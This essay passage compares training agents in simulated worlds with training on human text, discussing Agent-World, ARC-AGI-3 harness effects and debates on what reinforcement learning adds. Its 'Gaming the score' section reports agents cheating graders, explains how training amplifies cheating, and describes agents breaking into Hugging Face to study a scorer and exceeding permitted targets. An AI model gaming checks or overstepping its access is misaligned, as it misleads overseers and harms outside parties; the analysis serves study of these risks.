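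The numbers in this argument are rough, because nobody knows how to compare an update in a brain with a generation of selection. Discarding some learning is also useful, because it lets selection test how quickly agents learn. In the toy pipeline, an agent that starts afresh in a new box has to learn quickly to survive.

Pope's argument does show that designers should waste as little as possible. They can keep the general skills in an agent's weights and reset only its memory of the last world. XLand's agents did something similar when each generation began by imitating the one before. Designers can also let gradient descent do most of the training inside each agent and use selection only to choose between a few architectures or training settings. Each of these changes reduces the computation the search needs and also makes it less like evolution.

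### Simulation or human data

Agents can also inherit what earlier generations learned by reading what they wrote. In a forum exchange from when GPT-3 was still a leading model, one participant called training agents entirely in a simulation horribly inefficient. They argued that human language already contains, in compressed form, the results of evolution and of thousands of years of culture. An agent that starts without language has to rediscover all of that, and a brute-force search such as an evolutionary algorithm would need vastly more computing power to do so.

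The other participant replied that simulation is often cheaper. A simulated car can drive more miles in a day than a real one, and crashing it costs nothing. Minecraft might already be complex enough to produce general intelligence, and better physics would add little computation compared with running the agent. The designers could teach an agent language the way a child learns it, by surrounding the agent with adults who talk. This might take ten years of conversation, which a thousand volunteers could supply in a couple of weeks each.

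The reply is convincing for skills such as driving, where a simulator can check the result and writing about the task helps little. It is much weaker for language, and selection makes the problem worse because every agent needs people to raise it. A thousand volunteers could perhaps raise one agent, but a population of a thousand agents would need a million volunteers, and the next generation would need a million again. The designers could have language models play the adults, but then the agents would be learning indirectly from human writing.

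## Do today's language-model agents support the proposal?

Today's most capable AI agents first learned to predict human writing, then practised in task environments where they learned from rewards (reinforcement learning). Supporters of the proposal could cite these agents' success as evidence, but this training differs from the proposed method in important ways, and it is hard to tell which part of it produced which ability.

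### How the two pipelines compare

| | The proposal | Leading language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| First data | Simple artificial worlds | Text that people wrote |
| First task | Predict the next observation | Predict the next token |
| Start of interaction | When the worlds contain something to push | After training on text |
| Method of improvement | Selection in a population | Gradient descent on one network |
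| Change in environments | Richer and more realistic | More numerous and more varied |

Text prediction prepares a model for action better than it may seem. Zhu points out that the same training goal can teach a model different things, depending on what the model has to predict. Consider the sentence "The pan caught fire, so Maria put a lid on it, and the flames went out." Predicting the ending requires knowledge of what a lid does to a fire, while predicting the middle requires knowledge of what a sensible cook would do, which is a policy. If another text gives the result first and the explanation afterwards, the model has to infer the action that caused the result. A network trained to predict how balls bounce in a box doesn't learn these things, because nothing in the box acts towards a goal.

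The largest difference is therefore the human data. The order of training also differs. The proposal moves from simple environments to richer ones, whereas language models start with text that covers most of human life and then train in much narrower environments, such as mathematics problems, programming tests and simulated shops.

### Agent-World

In *Agent-World* (2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues at Renmin University of China and the company ByteDance describe the second stage in unusual detail. Their environments consist of databases and software tools that read or change them. To book a flight, for example, an agent has to check which seats are free, make the booking and then update a calendar, and each step affects the next. The researchers built the environments mostly automatically:

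1. They collected thousands of themes from descriptions of real online services, tool manuals and companies' product plans.
2. A language model searched the web for data on each theme, arranged it in a database, and went back several times to add more.
3. A second language-model agent wrote the tools, along with tests for each. The researchers kept a tool if it ran and passed more than half of its tests. This left 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.
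4. Language models then wrote the tasks. In one method, a program picks a chain of tools at random, favouring tools that need the previous one's output, and a model writes a request that the chain would fulfil. In the other, a model writes a request and a program with loops and conditions that solves it.
5. An agent tried each task five times, and the researchers discarded the task unless at least two attempts succeeded.

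The last step removes impossible tasks, as POET's minimum score did. But it also removes most tasks that the agent doing the checking cannot solve, so the method is better at spreading existing skills than at discovering new ones.

The researchers started with two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated 40,000 recorded runs by a ByteDance model. They then practised on 5,000 tasks, making eight attempts at each. An attempt scored one if it met every requirement and zero otherwise, and the training compared it with the other attempts at the same task:

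advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the actions in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. This comparison resembles selection, but the attempts all come from one network, which is never eliminated.

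After this training, the environments and the agent change together. The researchers sample five environments from each of 20 categories and have a language model write new tasks for them. A diagnostic agent studies the trained agent's failures and lists its mistakes and the environments where it did worst. The system then enlarges those environments' databases, writes more tasks that require the missing skills, and trains the agent on them.

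Dong and colleagues tested the results on 23 benchmarks. Three of these measure the use of tools directly:

| Benchmark | Skill | Qwen3-14B | After Agent-World training | Best of four commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Mark | Working with files, databases and websites | 3.4% | 13.3% | 54.7% |
| BFCL V4 | Calling software functions | 41.0% | 55.8% | 73.4% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 32.4% | 60.9% | 85.4% |

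The paper reports 65.4% for the trained model on τ²-Bench, but the model's scores on the test's three parts average 60.9%. The paper also claims in its summary that the trained models beat strong commercial ones, which its own results on these benchmarks contradict. The improvement over the original Qwen3 is still large, but uneven. On MCP-Mark, the score for database tasks rose from 9.5% to 38.1%, while the score for tasks on GitHub, a code-sharing site, stayed at 4.4%.

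The other 20 benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, web research and general assistance. The smaller model improved most on web research and programming and did not get worse at mathematics, even though none of this training was specific to the benchmarks. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the two trained models scored only 6.5% and 8.5%. Claude Opus 5, a leading commercial model from Anthropic, scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

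Two rounds of diagnosis and revision raised the larger model's score on BFCL V4 from 52.4% to 55.8%, with most of the gain in the first round. The same procedure raised the score of EnvScaler-8B, which other researchers had trained, from 47.6% to 50.0%. The revisions help, but after two rounds there is no sign that the agents keep improving at the same pace.

The effect of variety is the result most relevant to the proposal. As the number of environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the smaller model's average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the fastest gains before 500 environments. About half of this increase came from one test of web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The increase also includes whatever the model learned by imitating ByteDance's recordings, because the starting point is the original Qwen3-8B. The continued rise beyond ten environments is better evidence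 that variety helps, although more environments may also have meant more practice.

The Chinese company DeepSeek found something similar with a much larger model. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) describes reinforcement learning on 85,000 tasks in more than 1,800 synthetic environments. This training improved the model's results on τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and another test of tool use, while reinforcement learning on only programming and web search did not. The comparison is more direct evidence that variety helps, because both versions received reinforcement learning.

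More environments do not guarantee wider skill, though. In Dong and colleagues' tests, EnvScaler-8B, which had also trained in many synthetic environments, did worse than the original Qwen3-8B on two programming benchmarks. All these models had also learned from human text before training in any environment. Language models made the environments too, so human knowledge contributed to both the agents and their training environments.

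### ARC-AGI-3

The internet has many manuals and examples for software tools, so a language model may know how a tool works before trying it. Prior knowledge helps much less in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each game is a small two-dimensional world that changes when the player acts, and the player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. The player has to try things, work out how the objects behave, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it.

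The score depends on the number of actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that tries every action until something works will score badly even if it finishes, so the benchmark is a fair test of the fast learning that the proposal is meant to produce.

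Scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra. The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its environment and determine what it can remember between actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between actions and condenses the record when it gets too long.

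OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves when the history got too long. When Sol kept its reasoning and condensed the history, it scored 38.3% while producing a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

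Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the unpublished games. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better memory. The effect of memory appears to be large, because Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, far more than with maximum effort on the standard harness. The right figure for progress since March is 62.7%.

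The 99.9% is still informative because remembering what happened a moment ago is part of learning. A fair test of how fast a person learns a game would not erase their thoughts after every move. With its memory intact and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra also seems to build explicit world models. In one game, it noted the lengths of several moving parts, the position of each part's button, and the order in which to extend and shorten the parts. In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. This is much closer to Newton's method than to the orbit network's, although the laws of these games are simpler than those of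 most real environments.

This is the best evidence so far that an agent whose training began with prediction can quickly learn unfamiliar interactive worlds, but those worlds are small, with fixed rules, no randomness and a definite end. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Developers could also practise on the public games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, mentions more than a million recorded plays, so the format was familiar by September, though the hidden games may still have been new.

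Newer models have overtaken Astra on several other tests. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for Astra. Anthropic says the model got better at controlling robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. If independent tests confirm this, the transfer would be more surprising than success in games, because text contains few descriptions of how to move an arm.

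### What reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pre-training (the first stage, mostly prediction), reinforcement learning and alignment. This doesn't tell us how much each contributed. Astra supports the proposal if practice in environments creates new abilities. But if practice only makes the model use abilities it already learned from text, then those abilities came mostly from human writing, and agents trained without it might never become very capable.

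Researchers have tried to settle this by counting attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model that has trained only on text solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes it reliable on seven of them, with a success rate of 80%, but it no longer ever solves the other three:

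| Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models usually solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. The original models were also already fairly likely to produce the solutions that the trained models found. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did add new abilities.

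One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using a language model as the judge. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on AIME problems however many attempts each made. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the original models' solutions by hand and found valid reasoning in most, so guessing probably explains only part of their result.

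Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given. Training helped most on the tasks where the original model had been weakest.

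Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran a more controlled test in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning added real abilities when the first stage had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. A model could use a skill in a new kind of setting only if it had at least a little experience of that setting from the first stage. These conditions would explain why the earlier studies reached different conclusions, and graded environments are supposed to create them.

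For long tasks, the distinction between adding an ability and drawing one out becomes less useful. Agent-World tasks take more than 20 turns on average. A model that makes the right choice half the time at each of 20 turns will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If practice raises its accuracy to 97% per turn, it will succeed 54% of the time. The model could already make each of the right choices before practice, but it almost never completed the task.

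However this debate is resolved, text prediction, the first stage of training, has a large role because it supplies the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. The reported gains beyond the original model show that reinforcement learning can extend what a model learned from text, but not that it could replace learning from text.

### Gaming the score

All these gains are evidence of greater skill only if high scores reflect the skill being tested. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates an agent's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that cheated as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider either figure robust, and its tasks cannot reliably measure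 horizons above 16 hours. Even so, a gap this large is a serious warning that keeping whatever scores best can reward cheating.

Training can strengthen cheating in the same way it strengthens skill. Suppose that of eight attempts at a task, one solves it honestly, two fool the program that checks the answer, and five fail. The three that pass each score one and get the same advantage, 1.29. Because two of those three cheated, training reinforces cheating twice as strongly as the honest solution, and more attempts will cheat in the next round. Selection in a population would have a similar effect, because the cheats would leave twice as many copies as the honest solution.

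Large collections of automatically built environments probably make this worse. A tool in Agent-World can fail almost half of its tests and remain in use, and for some tasks another language model judges whether the agent has succeeded. People cannot closely inspect thousands of these environments, but an agent may visit each one many times.

Agents can also look for the scoring system outside their environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI then built a test of whether an agent with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is an improvement, but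 it could also mean that Astra recognises the situation. OpenAI also built both the model and the test.

### An experiment with and without human data

To find out what human text contributes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without it. One version would have four groups:

| Group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Predict human text | Practise in graded environments |
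| B | Predict artificial worlds | Practise in the same environments |
| C | Predict human text | Predict more human text |
| D | Practise in graded environments | Continue practising |

Every group would get the same network design and the same total computation, including the computation needed to run its environments. Comparing A with B would show what human text adds, and comparing A with C would show what practice adds. Group D would test whether prediction is a useful first stage. Hand-written programs would have to generate the environments, because a language model would reintroduce human text into groups B and D.

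The final test would need new games without words, as in ARC-AGI-3, because a test in English would exclude the groups that had never seen English. Group C, which has never acted, would need a short period to learn the controls, and all groups should get the same practice period. The researchers would count the actions each agent needs and check for cheating before comparing scores.

The researchers would need to test several sizes of network, because human text might only provide a head start. Training all four groups with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would take about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, less than a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. A large company could easily afford it. Stern and colleagues took a small step in this direction by comparing artificial data with text at equal computation, but they measured how well models predicted text, which favours training on text.

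If group B needed ten times as much computation as group A to reach any given score, human text would be a shortcut that designers could replace with more computation. If B instead fell further behind A with each increase in size, or stayed near zero while A improved, text would be providing something that those artificial worlds lack. Designers would then need better worlds, because more computation alone would not supply what was missing.
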